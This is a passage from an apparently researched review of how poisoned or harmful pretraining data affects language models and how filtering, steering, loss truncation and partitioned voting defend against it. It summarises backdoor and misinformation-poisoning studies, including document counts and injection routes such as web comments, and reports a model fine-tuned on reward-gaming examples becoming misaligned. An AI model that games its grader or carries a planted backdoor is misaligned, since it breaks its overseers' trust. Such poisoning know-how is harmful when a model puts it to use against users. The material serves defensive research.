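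Fewer parts might work in practice. Splitting the corpus into three would leave about 83 poisoned documents in each part, fewer than the 100 that failed. This is a guess from the results, not a guarantee, and an attacker could respond by planting three times as many documents.

### False claims that compete with true ones

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a medical myth can't rely on a context that appears in no other documents, because other people have written about the same subject. If a corpus contains 2,000 false articles and 20,000 accurate ones on the subject, the local contamination rate is about 9%. With ten times as many accurate articles and the same 2,000 false ones, the rate would be about 1%. The theory predicts that the share of false text within the topic determines the outcome for claims like this.

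In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset (summarized by AHRQ, a US health agency, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). The misinformation made up 0.001% of the data. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this was 2,000 articles, or one million of 100 billion tokens. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Common medical benchmarks also failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the work took place.

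This result is less strange than the low overall rate makes it look. If text about the targeted subjects made up 0.01% of the corpus, the false articles would be roughly a tenth of that text. The headline result also comes from one amount of poison in one size of corpus, so either the number of false articles or their share of the data could explain it.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier step, whether planted text would reach a training corpus at all. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they simulated replacing real comments with poisoned ones, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages that still carried them passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying these three percentages gives an inclusion rate of about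 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The true rate could be lower, because they posted nothing on live websites and many sites block automated comments.

Text planted in advertisements never reached the corpus, because crawlers that save the original page code don't capture the ads' content. When a language model rewrote the documents, as some developers do to improve their data, gibberish attacks disappeared but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived. Because a backdoor relies on unusual strings, adding clean data doesn't dilute it, but those strings also make it easier to remove.

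Graf and colleagues then pretrained models on about 40 tokens per parameter, adding short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the same company. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The rows below pair a smaller model with a larger one that saw a similar amount of poison, calculated from the size of each corpus.

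| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 points |

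In the first two pairs, similar amounts of poison had similar effects despite a tenfold difference in share. At a constant share of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The number of documents therefore fits these results better than share, though the last pair shows some effect of share. The evidence is only suggestive, because the larger models may have learned more from each passage. Clean text also probably did little to counteract the poison, since few web pages make such direct comparisons. In the larger models, most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

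A falsehood can also have more effect on a model when it follows a consistent rule than when it is a random error of the same frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely matched frequencies would divide its probability equally between the two. The larger models gave the correct answer about 55% of the probability when the wrong answers were unpredictable, but about 43% when the wrong answers followed a learnable rule.

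For false claims in general, the case for local share rests mostly on theory. None of these studies included the most direct test, which would be to keep the number of false documents fixed while adding true ones on the same subject.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned data works only when clean data is added. If clean data simply diluted the poison, it would either weaken the planted behaviour or leave it unchanged. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael, which produced lists containing no German. Earlier research had shown that a model's traits can pass to a copy of it through such apparently unrelated data, but a copy fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers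 added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else.

Extra training doesn't explain the difference. The copy still produced no German when it trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. Twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4%. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and vanished when all of them were poisoned.

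The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming a grading test, each with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. When all 970 examples showed gaming, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful attitudes or intentions. When only 20% did, and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%, so fewer bad examples at a lower share produced more bad behaviour. The rate under the normal prompt stayed at about 4.5%, close to that of the model before fine-tuning.

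Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the German trait could belong to either. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature and linking the trait to it takes a smaller change to the model. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is then

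L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays near 6% however much clean data there is, so the formula also implies a minimum count.

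The local contamination rate cannot explain this, because it was 100% with or without the clean lists: every training example that mentioned Michael was poisoned. But the test questions had only the name in common with those examples. Which examples count as similar to a new prompt depends on the features the model has learned to rely on, and clean data can change those features.

The finding is compatible with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned samples always came with plenty of contrasting clean text. In their Llama experiments, every harmful request with a trigger had a counterpart without one. But clean data doesn't always help an attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which backdoors planted through human preference data failed when the poisoned share was below about 5%. In their own German experiment, general instruction data did not strengthen the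 attack. They tested only fine-tuning, on small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

### Harmful text that nobody planted

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to ordinary harmful text. By the estimate given earlier, FineWeb alone contains about 950 million toxic pages. If any 250 of them could give a model a harmful disposition that appeared in all contexts, no model trained on web text would be usable. The poisoned documents worked because they all paired one rare string with one behaviour. The closest natural equivalent is text from the kind of online community described earlier, whose members share a vocabulary and a message.

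The overall share matters more for average performance on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared models trained on corrupted data with matched clean models and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the contamination rate, ε. In a smooth model the power would be 2, because the parameters shift in proportion to ε and the loss is flat at its minimum. A tenfold cut in contamination would then reduce the damage a hundredfold. The measured powers were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Each comparison used a fixed number of training tokens, so the share and number of corrupted documents rose together, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

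Falsehoods that nobody planted can also cluster in the same documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This clustering is mild. It is also an indirect measure of false content, because an event can be labelled false when the article correctly reports that it did not happen.

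A source can make up a much larger share of the data in one language than in another. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart comes from state media. The share is 17.8% of the Uyghur pages but only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Chinese has many more state media pages, but it also has far more text from other sources. About three-fifths of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets under government editorial control, so these outlets supply roughly a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. State media is not necessarily false, and these figures measure exposure, not influence. But the paper also describes an experiment from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable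 to the Chinese government. If the effect of such text depends on its share within each language, a model's answers should reflect a government's view more in Uyghur than in Chinese, even though the model was trained on many more state media pages in Chinese.

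## What happens when harmful text is filtered out

Developers usually deal with harmful text by filtering, which means removing the documents or tokens that a classifier or word list flags before training. In Huber's model, a filter lowers the contamination rate ε. Suppose it catches a share r of the harmful documents, called its recall, and wrongly removes a share f of the clean ones. The contamination rate of the remaining text is then

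ε′ = ε(1 − r) / [ε(1 − r) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)].

If 1% of documents are harmful (ε), and a filter removes 90% of the harmful documents (r) and 5% of the harmless ones (f), the harmful share falls to about 0.11%. But in a corpus of a billion documents, 10 million are harmful before filtering, and one million of those remain afterward.

### The share and the number that remain

Effects that average over the whole corpus, such as how often a model writes something harmful without a prompt, should depend on the share of harmful text that remains. The filter reduces these effects about ninefold. The number of harmful documents that remain matters more for anything a model can learn from a fixed number of examples. If one in a thousand of the remaining million documents repeats the same rare claim, the model still sees it a thousand times. The same recall could be enough to stop a deliberate attack.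 It would leave only 25 of the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, too few for their backdoor to work, though an attacker could plant more.

What a model does in a particular context x depends on the local contamination rate there. Filtering multiplies the odds that a document beginning with x is harmful:

ε′(x)/(1 − ε′(x)) = [ε(x)/(1 − ε(x))] · (1 − r(x))/(1 − f(x)),

where r(x) and f(x) are the filter's recall and false positive rate in that context. With the same 90% and 5%, a local rate of 90.9% falls only to about 51%. If every document with a certain phrase is harmful, the local rate stays at 100% until the filter has removed the last of them.

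Recall also varies between contexts. The GPT-4o prompt described earlier was weakest on disinformation and similar content. If a filter catches half of the harmful text on some subject and removes 60% of the clean text, it raises the contamination rate on that subject. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, gives examples of misses and false alarms. The filters missed an advertisement for cannabis gummies that annotators had marked as an invitation to substance abuse. As an example of a false alarm, an annotator objected to removing a sentence because people with a medical condition would lose useful information.

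### The cost of losing clean text

In the example with a billion documents, the filter also removes 49.5 million clean ones, which make up 85% of everything it deletes. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied the effect of such losses for quality filters, which target repetitive, low-quality or non-English text rather than harmful content. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of the sample. They then trained models for many passes on the sample and on each version, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner corpora. The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample. For all of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that training would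 take about 10³⁰ operations before the unfiltered data gave better results, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

Their results fit the idea of a local contamination rate. When they added twice as much text as the original sample, all of it in documents with shuffled words, the average loss of a 330-million-parameter model on ordinary text improved. The improvement disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no context for recognising a shuffled document and the local rate therefore equals the overall rate. Text that looks reliable but makes false claims should do more damage. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents state it, but they did not test this.

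### Removing dangerous knowledge

The most successful filtering experiments removed specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that someone could use to cause mass harm. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They used a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material and measured what the models knew with an existing set of exam questions.

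The filtering pipeline first checks each document against a long list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then review the rest and put the harmless ones back into the training data. This takes less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

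O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous subject when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. Multiple-choice scores were harder to interpret, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

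The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the subject. The filtered models remained resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards added in post-training usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguard used for comparison. But 10,000 steps is not much training, and the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good data.

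Filtering's protection disappears when someone supplies the facts. When given a passage that contained the answer, filtered models could answer questions about the subject, just as unfiltered ones could. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject to reduce the models' knowledge further, but this often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents made them more familiar with biology in general.

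Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. It caused no significant loss on harmless tests.

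Chen and colleagues also compared several classifiers. When they added the one that scored best on test documents as a second filtering step, the filter got worse, and the model ended up with slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. A language model had written the test documents, which may be too different from real web pages. Recall measured on such documents can therefore be a poor guide to the contamination rate a filter will leave.

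Neither experiment shows whether knowledge depends on the share of hazardous documents or on their number, because filtering reduced both. The near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a model doesn't learn a fact at all when too few documents contain it. If knowledge instead fell in proportion to ε, a filter with 90% recall would leave a tenth of it.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

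A harmless document can contain a few sentences of unwanted text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. They therefore tested filters that act on single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In both versions, the model isn't trained to predict the medical tokens. One version leaves those tokens in the input, while the other replaces them with a placeholder.

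Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. For the largest model, hiding medical tokens worsened these predictions as much as cutting the training computation more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold. On two medical exams, the models trained with token filtering scored close to chance. Their scores dropped a little in biology and didn't change noticeably in more distant subjects.

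Filtering became more effective as models grew. If a filter only reduced the amount of medical text by a constant factor, and the loss followed a simple power law in that amount, filtering would be equivalent to about the same cut in computation at every model size. The effect may have grown because the medical text a filter misses is less informative than the text it catches.

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and even a few more random errors made filtering much less effective. They found that a weak classifier can still work if it removes text more aggressively, because a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. The formula for ε′ shows the same trade-off. Suppose a stricter threshold raises recall from 90% to 99% but also raises the share of clean text lost from 5% to 30%. The contamination rate then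 falls from 0.11% to about 0.014%, and 100,000 harmful documents remain instead of a million.

### Toxic text and easier detoxification

Results for toxicity are more mixed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found in 2023 that models trained on less toxic text wrote less of it. But the filtered models were also worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Li and colleagues suspected that removing toxic text might also make a model harder to correct later.

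To test this, they trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, the word-filtered web corpus described earlier, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering and direct preference optimization (DPO). Steering identifies directions in a model's internal state that separate toxic text from other text, and pushes the state away from toxicity as the model writes. DPO is a common form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of test prompts, where lower is better.

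| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose, up to 20%. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a share of about 10%, then rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text.

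The untreated models became more toxic, as the theory predicts, but their toxicity rose far less than the toxic share of the corpus. Mendu and colleagues judged 2.1% of C4 pages toxic, so adding 10% 4chan text raised the toxic share nearly sixfold, while the toxicity scores rose by only 20% and 48%. The local contamination rate could explain this. If a prompt is 100 times as common in toxic text as in clean text, its local rate is already 68% when the overall rate is 2.1%, and rises only to 93% when the overall rate is 12%.

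The proposed reason for the easier correction concerns how a model stores concepts. A network usually represents more features than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where v_i is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature i. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, this is about 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it dropped towards that of the other features as its share grew. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen more toxic text represents it more distinctly. Steering can then suppress it with less damage to other abilities.

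The evidence from the larger models supports this only partly. Linear probes detected toxicity only about one percentage point better on average in the model trained on data with 25% 4chan text. The difference was clearer among the most accurate attention heads, which are the components that steering adjusts. Weak steering made the model with 10% 4chan text less toxic than medium steering made the clean model, and it harmed general predictions less. But strong steering harmed those predictions more in the model with 4chan text than in the clean one.

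Several features of the experiment limit what it implies for practice. The models were small, each was trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, and all the added toxic text came from a single forum. A model might represent the style of 4chan distinctly without having a better general concept of toxicity. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations showed the same pattern as DPO, but the improvement on ToxiGen was less than two points. In a test of attacks on steered models, 92 of 200 attempts succeeded against the clean model and 77 against the one trained on 10% 4chan text, a difference that could be due to chance.

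A much longer training run also suggests that filtering alone is a weak defence. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests. The other models also saw examples of refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, so the comparison doesn't show that raw toxic text is useful.

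### Unsafe images without unsafe examples

The clearest measurements of how harm varies with ε come from image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, including violence, nudity and self-harm. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content. The output figures below come from the classifier that sorted the training images. Three other classifiers showed the same pattern, but the absolute rates differed by up to a factor of two.

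| Images in the collection | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting repeats | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images led to more unsafe output in the smaller collection, where they made up a larger share. When unsafe images made up 1.2% of the collection, collections of one million and eight million images gave similar results, although the smallest collection did worse, perhaps because it had too little variety. The share of unsafe images therefore predicts the outcome better than the number of distinct unsafe images does.

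However, every model trained for the same number of steps, so a higher share of unsafe images also meant more exposures to them. To separate the effects of share and exposure count, Friedrich and colleagues trained one model for twice as long on a collection with 0.6% unsafe images. This gave it as many exposures as a model trained for the usual time at 1.2%, but 18.8% of its output was unsafe, compared with about 20% for the other model. The result favours share as the explanation, though the gap is small. It also fits the difference from backdoors, since ordinary visual subjects, unlike rare triggers, have many clean examples.

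If harm rose in proportion to ε, the increase of 4 points at 1.2% would imply about 32 points at 9.6%, but the actual increase was 9.8. A high local contamination rate would produce this kind of levelling off. If the test prompts resemble captions that are 40 times as common for unsafe images as for safe ones, the local rate would be 33%, 68% and 81% at the three shares above zero. If unsafe output rises in proportion to the local rate, and would rise by 12.5 points at a local rate of 100%, the predicted increases are 4.1, 8.5 and 10.1 points. The measured increases were 4.0, 8.9 and 9.8. Both the 40 and the 12.5 were chosen to fit the data, so this is only a consistency check. For harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data contained.

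Even with no known unsafe images in training, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. The original classifier had probably missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the images that all four classifiers labeled safe. Unsafe output fell to 13.6%. Only 1% of the images in the original collection had been flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Based on the measured curve, those images could explain three or four percentage points of the unsafe output, but not the rest. When the training data was real photographs from the web, filtered by the original classifier, 23.1% of the output was unsafe.

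Part of the remainder may come from the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, because it had learned from other data. Replacing it with an encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered unsafe output to 9.6%. But removing the direction for unsafe content from the usual encoder's output made no difference. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image model itself can probably combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid separately may be able to put them in one scene.

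If a filter removes all harmful text, ε is zero, and the formula for the local contamination rate gives zero for any context that occurs in the clean data. For a prompt unlike anything in the training data, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so Huber's model doesn't cover this case. The language model's output then depends on how it generalises from the clean data. Even a perfect filter therefore cannot guarantee harmless output for unusual prompts.

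Later training can also weaken the benefit of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive and entirely safe images, the cleanest model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the others, but by a smaller margin.

### Facts and attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but works less well for propensities such as toxicity. A model cannot reliably guess a particular laboratory result it has never read, but it can write an insult using words and grammar from harmless text, and a user can supply the hostile tone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

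Rathi and Radford's experiments on refusals fit this explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. Rathi and Radford think it learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction would not work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. The model trained with document filtering, however, refused many harmless requests as well.

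In the image experiment, nudity and sexual content increased most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship. A model may need examples to draw a body accurately, whereas it can produce a hateful image by combining ordinary elements. But weapons made up more than a third of the unsafe images in the unmodified collection and accounted for only 0.8 of the roughly four points of added unsafe output. The effect of examples therefore varies even among things a model can depict directly.

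Other differences between the studies could explain part of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues used a broad word list that removed much of a technical field, while toxicity is harder to detect, and some almost certainly survives filtering in any large corpus. They also tested models' knowledge, while the toxicity studies tested the text models produced. Filtering has some effect in both cases, since it does reduce toxicity in untreated base models. A more direct test would remove a set of facts and an attitude from the same corpus with equal recall, then measure how much training it takes to restore each.

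Some text can both teach a model a harmful skill and encourage it to use that skill. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out papers that describe how AI systems could deceive their developers, as well as documents that encourage such deception. Filtering may become less effective as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies in the prompt.

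## Training methods that limit bad text without deleting it

A filter has to judge each document before training starts, and every false alarm removes clean text. An alternative based on robust statistics is to keep the corpus and change the training so that a small share of bad text has little effect on the result. A median is similarly insensitive to a few extreme numbers, but ordinary pretraining lacks this protection because its loss has no upper limit.

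### Skipping the least likely examples

Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto introduced in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), skips the examples with the highest loss. Training begins as usual on all the data, since early losses say little about quality. The procedure then tracks the losses on the last 10,000 examples and makes no update for the share c with the highest losses. If p_t is the distribution of the remaining data, the model's distribution p_θ satisfies

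TV(p_θ, P_ε)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p_θ) + 2c + c².

The ordinary version of this bound has no c terms, but it uses the divergence from all the data, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data. Truncation avoids this, but its guarantee is weak. Even if the model fits the remaining data perfectly, c = 5% allows a total variation distance of up to 0.32. When c is above about 41%, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

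Kang and Hashimoto used c = 60% when they trained a network to write headlines for news articles. They had checked 300 headlines from the dataset by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article. The average loss on those headlines was 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. With truncation, a quality score based on human judgements rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

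The method worked here because an invented detail is hard to predict from the article. But a high loss can also mean that the context allows many good continuations, or that the model hasn't learned enough yet, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Error Norm Truncation*. They instead measure the Euclidean distance between the model's whole prediction and the actual outcome, and skip tokens with a large distance, where the model confidently expected something else. Suppose the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. The distance is 0.995 if the model spreads the other 99% evenly over 99 tokens, and 1.40 if it puts the whole 99% on one wrong token.

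Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, from scratch on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Perplexity on held-out text was 25.9 with ordinary training, 24.6 with loss truncation and 24.3 with their method. They also trained translation models on data with untranslated sentences mixed in. When the added sentences equalled half the original data, their method raised the translation score from 28.6 to 32.4. When they equalled a tenth, both kinds of truncation did worse than ordinary training. *Don't Take It Literally* (2021) reports the opposite pattern for loss truncation, with small gains at low or moderate noise and poor results at high noise.

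A model's confidence can also be misplaced. If most pages repeat a misconception, the few pages that correct it will look like errors by either measure.

### Removing examples by their gradients

The gradient of the loss on one example shows how that example would change the parameters. Sever, an algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2018, applies the filter described earlier to these gradients. It trains a model, computes a gradient for every example, removes the examples that lie farthest along the direction in which the gradients vary most, retrains, and repeats. Levine and Feizi note in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) that the final model provably approximates one trained on clean data, but only under assumptions about the clean distribution.

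Those assumptions are hard to supply for text. Bahng and Zhang describe how such filters generally work. The designer lists conditions that clean data should meet, and when the data violate one, the filter uses the violation to find the samples responsible. Nobody has such a list for language, and legitimate text such as source code would stand out along with the harmful text.

The method also requires a lot of storage and computation. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so storing the gradients of a billion documents for a model with a billion parameters would take two million terabytes at two bytes per number. Compression would help, but Li and colleagues consider even computing a separate gradient for each example impractical on large datasets. Kang and Hashimoto chose truncation because few other robust procedures scale to large collections of text.

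### Splitting the corpus and voting

In Levine and Feizi's version of the voting defence, a hash function turns each document's content into a number that assigns it to one of k parts. Adding or deleting one document can therefore affect only one model. If the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, it takes more than about

(n₁ − n₂)/2

additions and deletions to change the result. This guarantee needs no assumption about the bad data and no knowledge of ε, but it can never cover more than k/2 documents.

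Splitting the data into more parts (a larger k) raises that ceiling but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, Levine and Feizi got 70.2% accuracy with 50 parts, and for half of the test images, no nine changes to the training data could overturn the correct answer. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee for half of the images fell to five changes, presumably because weaker models agree less often.

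Training many small models on separate parts of the data can take less time than training one large model. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used smaller models as the number of parts grew. On 1.28 million images, training 16 small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. However, classifying the test images took six to eight times as long, because every model had to process each image.

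In a rough calculation for pretraining, dividing FineWeb's 17.2 trillion tokens into 501 parts would leave about 34 billion for each, enough for a model with 1.7 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 501 models would take about a five-hundredth of the computation needed to train one model of their combined size on the whole corpus. But the developer would have to run all 501 small models to generate each token of a reply. The guarantee would cover at most 250 of FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents. It would do nothing about the 3.9% of pages that are toxic, because each part would contain about the same proportion of toxic pages.

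Generated text adds another difficulty, because changing one token changes the context for all later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the poison cannot change any token of a reply, while validity means it cannot produce a particular harmful reply. A harmless change of wording violates stability but not validity.

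They divided 50,000 examples of requests to software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the models' vote to a different valid request. On a single graphics processor, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data.

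Voting can help even where no guarantee applies. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of a dataset of human preferences, so all 20 parts almost certainly contained poison. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

### Rare truths and common harms

A page with the only account of an obscure subject can have a high loss and an unusual gradient, and only one of the voting models is trained on it. So all of these methods tend to suppress uncommon knowledge. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why this can reduce accuracy. When data have a long tail of rare cases, the main obstacle to accuracy is too little data about those cases, not wrong labels. To get close to the lowest possible error, a learner may have to memorise examples that it has seen only once. A learner memorises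 an example if it predicts the label correctly when the example is in the training data, but probably would not if the example were left out.

Suppose a fifth of a corpus's million documents concern 200,000 rare subjects, with an average of one document each, and knowing about one subject doesn't help with another. By chance, about 36.8% of the subjects have no document, 36.8% have exactly one, and 26.4% have two or more. A learner that remembers everything can answer questions about 63.2% of the rare subjects, while one that ignores any document that is the only one on its subject can answer questions about only 26.4%. If a fifth of all questions concern rare subjects, and both learners answer the rest correctly, ignoring these documents doubles the overall error rate from 7.4% to 14.7%.

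The second learner ignores about 73,600 true documents. If the corpus also contained 10,000 false documents, each the only one on its subject, the learner would ignore more than seven true documents for every false one.

Looking more closely at how a model responds to an example doesn't show whether the example is useful. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, useful rare examples and useless or mislabelled ones both strongly affect the model's prediction for the example itself. Only the useful ones help with other examples, and a developer can check this only with test questions on the same rare subject. A model that learns less from useful rare examples may also lose more than single facts, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising such examples helps models combine features in new ways. However,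 *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets, and that memorisation can hurt when the noise rate is high.

Common harmful text creates the opposite problem because it isn't an outlier. If ε is the contamination rate, the ideal model gives any document at least ε times the probability that the contaminating distribution Q gives it. Its loss on a harmful document is therefore at most ln(1/ε) higher than that of a perfect model of Q alone. At a contamination rate of 0.1%, this is 6.9 for the whole document. If a typical loss is 2.5 per token, a 1,000-token document has a total loss of 2,500, so the difference is less than 0.3%. Repetitive abuse may well have a lower loss than a chemistry patent or a poem, in which case loss truncation would skip the patent or poem before it skipped the abuse.

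### Marking the source

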